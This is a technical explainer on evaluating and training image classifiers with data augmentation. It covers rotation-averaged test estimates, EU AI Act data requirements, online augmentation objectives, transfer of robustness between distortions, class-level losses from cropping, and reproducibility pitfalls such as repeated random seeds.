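Rotated copies can improve a final estimate in one situation, when images are equally likely to appear at any angle. A cell under a microscope, for example, has no right way up, and its orientation in the picture depends on how the sample happened to fall on the slide. Rotating the images therefore doesn't change the mix of conditions.

The mathematics comes from Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, who mainly study training. They assume exact invariance, which means that a labelled item *X* and its rotated version *gX* have the same probability distribution for every rotation *g* in the set. Let *f*(*X*) be any quantity calculated from an item, and let

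*f̄*(*x*) = E_*g*[*f*(*gx*)]

be its average over all the rotations. They prove that *f̄* has the same mean as *f*, and that the variance splits into two parts:

Var(*f*(*X*)) = Var(*f̄*(*X*)) + E[Var_*g*(*f*(*gX*))].

The last term can't be negative, so averaging never increases the variance.

Because this holds for any *f*, it also covers test scores. If *f* is 1 when the model classifies an item correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the mean of *f* is the model's accuracy. If a tester tests the model on every image at all four quarter turns and averages the results, the estimate of accuracy stays unbiased and usually becomes more precise.

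The gain depends on how often the model's result changes between orientations of the same image. If the results for any two orientations have a correlation of 0.6, the earlier formula for correlated copies shows that 2,000 images in four orientations give as much precision as about 2,860 images in one. If the model is right about each image in every orientation or wrong in every orientation, the last term is zero and the extra copies add no precision.

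When the invariance is only approximate, averaging introduces bias, and more images don't remove it. In the earlier example with 2,000 signs, accuracy was 94.9% on the originals and 89.9% on the rotated copies. Pooling the two gives 92.4%, which would be right only for roads where about half of the signs lean. Pooling would therefore have added a bias of 2.5 points to reduce a standard error that was only about 0.5 points on the originals.

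For microscope images of tissue, Ameen and colleagues recommend transforming the test set after separating it from the rest of the data. The theory supports this in principle, and pathologists read tissue in any orientation. But the results from Ameen and colleagues suggest that the invariance was not exact. If it were, each network's average accuracy should have been the same on the untouched and transformed test images. It was about the same for networks trained on transformed images, but the other networks did markedly worse on the transformed test images.

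The researchers take the lower scores to be more realistic, but there are at least two other possible explanations for them. The photographs were wide, at 3,136 by 2,352 pixels, and the researchers resized them to squares after rotating them. If the software squeezed the pictures to fit, a round cell became a tall oval in an original and a wide oval after a quarter turn, and a network trained only on originals would have had no examples of wide ovals. The other possibility is leakage, with pictures of the same slide in both the training and test sets. Unrotated test images would then resemble the training images more closely than rotated ones do, and the higher score would be misleading.

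The study's confidence intervals are also too narrow because the researchers counted all eight versions of each image as separate trials. If the correlation between versions were 0.6, the intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide.

Pictures taken from above need a similar check. A drone may fly in any direction, so a car in its photographs may point anywhere. But satellite images usually have north at the top, and the midday sun in Europe is in the south, so shadows in satellite images of Europe tend to point up the page. Rotating such an image by 180 degrees makes the shadows point down, which would hardly ever happen in the images the system is used on. For square pictures of either kind, quarter turns are safer than other angles because they cause no blur or blank corners.

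Something similar applies when software produces the variation seen in use. People crop AI images before posting them, so the cropped copies used to test Meta's detector are realistic as long as the crops resemble the ones people make.

### What European law requires of test data

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 10 requires their training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). The Act defines testing data as data for "providing an independent evaluation of the AI system" before it goes on the market, according to the copy in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*. Article 15 separately requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

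The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, still requires all three kinds of data to meet quality criteria and to be managed in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. But most developers now have longer to comply. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

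These requirements don't forbid transformed test data. But a company that tested a medical network only on darkened X-rays would struggle to show that its data represent a hospital where most X-rays are well exposed. If those X-rays were copies of training images, the evaluation wouldn't be independent either. Results on the darkened copies could still be useful evidence for the robustness requirement, alongside results on ordinary X-rays.

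### Reporting the two results side by side

Developers should therefore keep the original test set for the final evaluation and report the transformed results next to the original ones. For the sign classifier, they would first split the photographs by physical sign. They would then use rotated copies of the validation images to find weaknesses and choose between models. They would run the model on the original and rotated test images only once it was final, and make no further changes in response to the results.

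If developers change the model after seeing these results, they need new test images for the next final evaluation. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends a fresh "lockbox", a set that nobody opens until the end. Copies of the old images at new angles wouldn't be enough, because they would still show the signs that influenced the change.

With the earlier figures and an invented set of photographs of real leaning signs, the report might look like this:

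| Test images | Number | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched final evaluation set | 2,000 | 94.9% | 93.9% to 95.9% |
| Rotated copies of the same images | 2,000 | 89.9% | 88.6% to 91.2% |
| Other signs that really lean | 300 | 89.3% | 85.8% to 92.8% |

The first row estimates performance in use, provided that the test photographs resemble what the car will encounter. The second shows how much rotation reduces performance, and should include the paired interval of 3.9 to 6.1 points. The third checks whether real leaning signs are harder than rotated copies, and there is no evidence here that they are. The report should also give the angles, the software and how the images were split, much as ISO's draft standard on robustness calls for testers to document every tool that transformed their data.

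Keeping the rows separate also lets users estimate accuracy for conditions that differ from those in the test set. In a town where 10% of signs lean, the expected accuracy is about 0.9 × 94.9 + 0.1 × 89.9, or 94.4%. A single score for a mixture of originals and copies isn't enough to calculate this.

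## What changes when the transformations are applied online during training?

When a rotation test exposes a weakness, developers often rotate the training images too. Doing this online, with a new random angle each time, can remove much of the weakness, but it changes what later rotation tests measure and leaves no saved set of rotated images to inspect.

### One training step

For the sign classifier, a training step with online rotation goes like this:

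1. Load a photograph of a sign and its label.
2. Draw an angle at random, from 15 degrees left to 15 degrees right.
3. Rotate the photograph by that angle and keep the label.
4. Run the network on the rotated copy and compute the loss.
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss.
6. Discard the copy.

The software handles a batch of images at once, each with its own angle. After 100 epochs, or passes through all the training images, the network has trained on each of the roughly 26,000 training signs at 100 angles. That makes 2.6 million pictures, none of which is saved to disk.

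Offline augmentation does the same work in advance. With five stored copies of each sign, the two compare as follows:

| | Offline, five copies | Online, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra images to store | about 130,000 | none |
| Angles per sign | 5 | 100 |
| Rotations to compute | about 130,000 | 2.6 million |
| What an exact repeat needs | the stored files | the same code, seeds and library versions |

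Transforming data online usually produces more variety than transforming it beforehand. Rotation is fast enough to repeat at every training step, but slower transformations are not. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on many kinds of distortion applied online, but left out one family because it took too long to generate for a large training set.

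### Average loss and maximum loss

Write *f*_θ for the network with weights *θ*, ℓ for the loss, and *P* for the distribution from which the software draws a transformation *t*. Online augmentation looks for the weights that minimise the expected loss over transformations:

min_θ (1/*n*) Σᵢ E_{*t*∼*P*}[ℓ(*f*_θ(*t*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ)].

Using one random angle per training step gives an adjustment that is correct on average, and the errors largely cancel over many steps, so there is no need to compute the expectation.

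The alternative is to minimise the maximum loss over a set *S* of allowed transformations:

min_θ (1/*n*) Σᵢ max_{*t*∈*S*} ℓ(*f*_θ(*t*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ).

The two objectives can favour different networks. Suppose the software draws one of 31 whole-number angles, from 15 degrees left to 15 degrees right. On a certain sign, network A has a loss of 0.05 at 30 of the angles and 2.0 at the last one, while network B has a loss of 0.12 at every angle. The first objective favours A, whose average loss is 0.113 compared with 0.12 for B, but the second favours B because A's highest loss is 2.0. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so at its bad angle A gives the correct answer a probability of only 14% and will probably misread the sign. B gives it 89% at every angle.

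Random training draws the bad angle one time in 31, so it trains on that angle in about 3% of its steps. Engstrom and colleagues used a harder method, which trains on the worst of ten random copies. That method would train on the bad angle whenever it appeared among the ten draws, which would happen 28% of the time. This helps to explain why the harder method raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet so much more than ordinary random training did.

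Training on the transformed copy with the highest loss has a drawback when some transformations in the range make the original label wrong. A network that classifies such a copy correctly has a very high loss on it, so the search for the worst copy will select the mislabelled ones. Training on random copies includes them only as often as they occur.

### Testing on angles the network has practised

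A rotation test after such training still uses new signs, but it measures how well the network handles rotations like those it was trained on. To find out whether the network handles rotation in general, the tester needs angles outside the training range.

*Building Deep, Equivariant Capsule Networks* provides a full grid of this kind. *Building Deep, Equivariant Capsule Networks* (2019) trained five types of network on five ranges of rotation and tested each on all five. These are the results for one type, DeepCaps, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten classes:

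| Trained on rotations up to | Tested upright | Up to 30° | Up to 60° | Up to 90° | Up to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 57.9% | 37.1% | 27.6% | 21.9% |
| 30° | 93.7% | 93.4% | 75.3% | 53.4% | 36.3% |
| 60° | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 80.8% | 49.9% |
| 90° | 93.1% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| 180° | 92.1% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

(Every range except the upright one also includes shifts of up to 2 pixels.)

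Accuracy hardly falls within the range of angles used in training. Outside that range it falls more steeply than it appears to in the table, because the wider tests also include angles from the training range. If the angles are uniformly distributed, half of those in the 60-degree test lie within 30 degrees. The network trained up to 30 degrees scored 75.3% on that test and 93.4% on the 30-degree test, so its accuracy between 30 and 60 degrees must have been about 57%. The same arithmetic gives about 9% between 60 and 90 degrees, which is no better than guessing.

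A network's design can extend the range of rotations it handles beyond those used in training. The paper's own network, SOVNET, is built to treat quarter turns of an image alike. After training on rotations of up to 90 degrees, it scored 91.4% on rotations through the full circle, compared with 62.5% for DeepCaps.

*RobustCaps* (Venkataraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma, 2022), a later paper from the same line of work, trained every network on the full circle and tested on the same five ranges. On CIFAR-10, the paper's own network scored between 91.3% and 92.0% across those ranges, and an ordinary ResNet-18 scored between 78.8% and 79.7%. Each network's accuracy varied little because no test angle lay outside the training range. The experiment compares how well the networks learn from rotated pictures, but without the rest of the grid it can't show whether any of them would handle rotations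 they weren't trained on.

### Does practice on one change help with another?

The main studies of this question date from 2018 to 2024, and most used convolutional networks that are now old. The studies' exact figures are outdated, but their experimental designs are still useful.

Geirhos and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and trained networks from scratch on distorted versions. Networks trained on a single distortion recognised objects under that distortion better than people did, though the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The benefit rarely carried over to other distortions, and the training sometimes made the network worse at them.

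Two networks were each trained on eight distortions, with one kind of noise left out. Both did well on the distortions they were trained on, but their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%. A network trained on that noise exceeded 70%, and guessing would give about 6%. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. One network was trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and failed on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The other was trained on uniform noise and failed on salt-and-pepper noise.

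*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still uses these distorted images and distortion-trained networks to compare human and machine vision, but it does not test whether the newest vision models fail in the same way.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that transfer depends on similarity, as a network measures it. Let *φ*(*x*) be the activity in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network when it processes image *x*. They describe a transformation *t* by the average change it causes there:

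*F*(*t*) = E_*x*[*φ*(*t*(*x*)) − *φ*(*x*)].

The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption is then

*d* = min_{*a*∈*A*} ‖*F*(*a*) − E_*c*[*F*(*c*)]‖,

where *A* is a large sample of transformations from the training scheme and *c* ranges over random versions of the corruption. They take the minimum because a few similar examples seem to be enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of noise and blur, its error on noisy images stayed low until the share of noise in the mixture was almost zero.

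They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions they tested, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Some of the similarities between training transformations and corruptions are easy to overlook. For example, their training software overlays several altered copies of an image, and overlaying shifted copies produces something like motion blur. Networks trained this way did better on motion blur, although blur was not one of the training transformations.

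This may also explain the noise result, since two kinds of noise that look alike to people can be far apart in a network's internal representation. The distance measure is imperfect, though. One of Mintun and colleagues' new noise corruptions was very different from the old ones by this measure, yet every training scheme they tried helped with it.

To see how far published methods had adapted to ImageNet-C, Mintun and colleagues built a second set from ten dissimilar corruptions. They chose the severities so that a network with ordinary training would make about as many errors on both sets:

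| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix, which overlays altered copies, were practically tied on ImageNet-C. But on the dissimilar set, AugMix kept more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on the dissimilar set, so it doesn't seem to be harder in general.

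Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could also explain why Taori and colleagues were more pessimistic than Hendrycks and colleagues about whether artificial robustness carries over to real photographs. The two groups used different artificial and real changes, and the artificial changes may have resembled the real ones more closely in one study than in the other.

Training on rotated images can improve accuracy on images altered in other ways. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a separate network with each of 39 transformations and tested all of them on 17 sets of altered images. Rotation raised average accuracy from 38.9% to 41.7%, while a wavy distortion lowered it by 3.5 points. But the augmented training sets were twice as large as the original, so part of the gain may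 come from longer training. The test sets also appear to include rotation itself, since 12 of the 17 seem to be the distortions that Geirhos and colleagues tested on people.

They also report that rotation raised accuracy on unaltered images from 89.06% to 93.75%. Their batch size was 256, and all the accuracies they list for unaltered images are multiples of 1/256, apart from rounding. If the figures come from a single batch, the gain is 12 images.

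### Categories the network has never seen rotated

Training can also apply a transformation such as rotation to some categories and not others. In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (2020), Zaidi, Boix and colleagues transformed half of the training images in certain categories and none in the others, then tested on transformed images from both groups.

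When only some categories were transformed in training, robustness to blur and similar filters spread to the other categories, and spread further as more categories were transformed, but robustness to rotation hardly spread at all. The rotation test used photographs of faces, with each person as a category, and accuracy on people the network had never seen rotated rose by only a few percent. The rotations seem to have been quarter and half turns, so robustness to smaller rotations may well spread better.

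When only a few categories were transformed during training, the network learned to use the transformation as a clue to the category. It classified transformed images from those categories almost perfectly, but it also assigned most transformed images from other categories to them. Similarly, if a carmaker rotated only stop signs because they matter most, the network might learn that a leaning sign is a stop sign. Rotating every class at the same rate avoids this. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues inserted frames and rulers regardless of diagnosis for the same reason.

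### Keeping some transformations out of training

These results suggest that testers should report scores on practised and held-out transformations separately, and never average the two. Suppose a network scores 97% on each of ten practised transformations and 60% on each of two held-out ones. The average over all twelve is 90.8%. Adding ten more practised transformations, also at 97%, raises the average to 93.6%, although the network is the same.

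Part of a transformation's range can also be held out of training. If training covers rotations up to 15 degrees, a test on rotations from 15 to 30 degrees shows how quickly accuracy falls beyond the trained range. This test should have its own row in the results.

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting transformations the way developers split images, with some for training, some for choosing settings and some for the final test. The groups should be dissimilar, because training on one blur also prepares a network for slightly different ones. The researchers doubt that the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for tuning are suitable, because they resemble the 15 test corruptions too closely.

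A held-out transformation doesn't stay held out for long. If the classifier fails on images with stickers and the developers add stickers to the training images, later sticker tests only measure how well it handles a change it was trained on. To test how it handles unfamiliar changes, the tester then needs a transformation that wasn't used in training.

*Augment like there's no tomorrow* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2022) mixes the two kinds of result. It compares networks trained to recognise prostate cancer in tissue images using StrongAugment, the paper's own online method, or one of three others. On altered test images, AUC was up to 50 percentage points higher with StrongAugment. Some of those tests changed the strength of the red, green or blue channel, which StrongAugment also does during training and the other three methods do not, at least not in that form. Other tests used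 noise, embossing and JPEG compression, which are not among the listed transformations of any of the four methods. These other tests are much better evidence of general robustness. Results on slides from other hospitals are better evidence still, because nobody designed the differences between hospitals.

### When some classes lose

Online augmentation can raise average accuracy and still harm particular classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported this in 2022 for random cropping, which cuts out part of each training image and enlarges it to full size. By default, the part can be as small as 8% of the image. Some ImageNet classes lost up to 20 points of accuracy compared with milder cropping.

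Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that doubtful labels explained much of this. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, or an object that fits more than one class, but the original labels allow only one answer. The researchers scored the same networks again with corrected labels that allow every plausible answer. For the 50 classes that had lost most, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11.

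Even the smaller figures may be a little high. Kirichenko and colleagues subtracted each class's accuracy at the strongest crop setting from its best accuracy at any setting. This difference can never be negative, so random variation alone produces some losses. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points.

The remaining losses occur because a crop keeps its original label even when it shows only part of the object. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, and after training on enough of these, the network classifies photographs of wheels as "car". Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning augmentation off for the classes it harmed, but this didn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that this failed because the errors on wheels come from the crops of cars. When they adjusted the augmentation of the classes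 that images were wrongly assigned to, accuracy on the harmed classes improved by 2.5%.

Road signs could have the same problem. If developers rotate "keep right" signs by up to 60 degrees, some copies look like leaning "keep left" signs but are still labelled "keep right". The model would then make errors on real "keep left" signs, and the developers would fix this by narrowing the rotation range for "keep right" signs. To notice the problem, they have to compare each class's accuracy with and without augmentation. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) summarizes this comparison as one number, the change in the range of accuracies across classes.

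Some classes tolerate much more cropping than others. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) trained a network to classify Fashion-MNIST pictures from random crops. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the crops removed 10% of the width and height, and was close to zero when they removed 43%. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crops removed 36%.

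### Objects that look larger in training

Besides lost labels, a mismatch in size may have contributed to the collapse on coats. Angelakis and Rass enlarged the training crops to full size but tested on whole pictures. At a crop of 43%, this made everything in the training images 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times as large as in the test images, so the test coats may have looked too small to the network.

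The standard ImageNet crop has a milder version of this effect. A crop with the same proportions as the picture and a share *s* of its area has sides √*s* times as long, so enlarging it to full size magnifies objects by 1/√*s*. If *s* is uniform between 0.08 and 1, the average magnification is

2(1 − √0.08) / 0.92 = 1.56.

When a network is trained on such crops and tested on whole pictures, objects are therefore 56% larger, on average, in training than in testing. Touvron and colleagues addressed this mismatch in 2019 with FixRes, which uses a higher resolution for testing than for training. Kirichenko and colleagues do the same, with training images 176 pixels wide and test images 224 pixels wide. This multiplies the average magnification by 176/224, reducing it to about 1.23.

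The mismatch can distort a transformation test. If a tester enlarges the test images to see whether the network tolerates a change of size, accuracy may rise because the enlarged objects are closer in size to those in the training images. The untransformed images in a paired comparison then differ slightly from the training images, as they did for Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network after training with random transformations.

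### Keeping a record of data that never existed as a file

An auditor can check stored copies for black corners, broken labels or classes with no rotated images. Online augmentation does not save the transformed images, so the auditor needs a record detailed enough to recreate them. That record must include the original data, the code, the probability and range of every transformation, the random seeds and the version of each library.

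The name of a method is not enough. Pohjonen and colleagues list the settings of the four methods they compared, and the rotation ranges alone differ greatly:

| Method | Largest rotation either way |
|---|---|
| RandAugment | 30° |
| RandAugment-HE | 90° |
| TrivialAugment | 135° |
| StrongAugment | 135° |

A rotation of 60 degrees is therefore held out for a network trained with the first method and practised for the other three. (For the first two, a further setting can narrow the range.)

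Their record is unusually detailed. It gives library versions and states that StrongAugment applies two to five different transformations to each image. But it lists torchvision, a library of image tools, as version 1.11.1. This is probably a typing error, because the version released with the PyTorch software they used was 0.11.1. A training program that automatically recorded the installed versions would avoid such errors.

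A seed can also fail to reproduce the same copies. Training software usually prepares images in several parallel processes, called workers, and changing the number of workers can change which image gets which angle. It is more reliable to calculate a separate seed for each copy from the image's number and the epoch. Anyone can then recreate the copy of sign 4,812 from epoch 37 without generating the other 2.6 million.

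Developers can also log the angles. At four bytes each, 2.6 million angles take up about 10 megabytes, while the rotated pictures, uncompressed and 224 pixels wide, would take up about 390 gigabytes. Saving a few hundred random copies as image files is also worthwhile, because people can spot a broken label in a picture but not in a list of angles.

### When random angles repeat

The record should include what the software did as well as what its developers intended, because a fault can make the two differ. In one well-known case, many developers used PyTorch to load images and NumPy, a numerical library, to draw the random angles. On systems where each new worker began as a copy of the main program, every worker started with the same state of NumPy's random number generator, so they all drew the same angles in the same order. At the start of the next epoch, new workers copied the same state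 and drew those angles again.

With four workers, the 26,000 training signs would get only about 6,500 different angles in each epoch, and the same 6,500 in every later one. For a single angle, this does little harm if the software shuffles the images, since 6,500 values cover 30 degrees very densely and each sign still gets new ones in later epochs. Without shuffling, every sign gets the same angle in every epoch. Because the code looks correct and runs without crashing, the developers believe that they are using online augmentation with 100 angles per sign, when they have in effect one fixed copy of each.

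PyTorch fixed the standard case in version 1.9, released in 2021, by giving each worker its own NumPy seed. The fix covers NumPy's shared generator, but if a program creates a separate generator before the workers start, each worker can still receive an identical copy. Older projects may also run on versions without the fix. A one-minute check is to print the first ten angles from every worker in two successive epochs and look for repeats.

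### Random transformations left on during validation

Validation images should not pass through the random training transformations. This mistake is easy to make when a program loads all the images with random rotation switched on and then divides them into training and validation sets. The same network then gets a different score each time it is evaluated.

Suppose there are 2,000 validation signs, and for 140 of them the network is right at half of the angles and wrong at the other half. It is always right or always wrong about the rest. The number of correct answers then varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or 5.9 signs, which is 0.30 percentage points of accuracy. This variation matters because developers typically save the network after each epoch and keep the version with the best validation score. If 20 versions were equally good, the best score would be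 about 0.55 points too high by luck, and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

Developers can solve this by switching off the random transformations and validating on untouched images. If they also want to monitor performance on rotated images, they can add a second validation set with fixed angles. These images can be stored as files or generated from a fixed seed for each image, so that every version of the network is tested on the same images.
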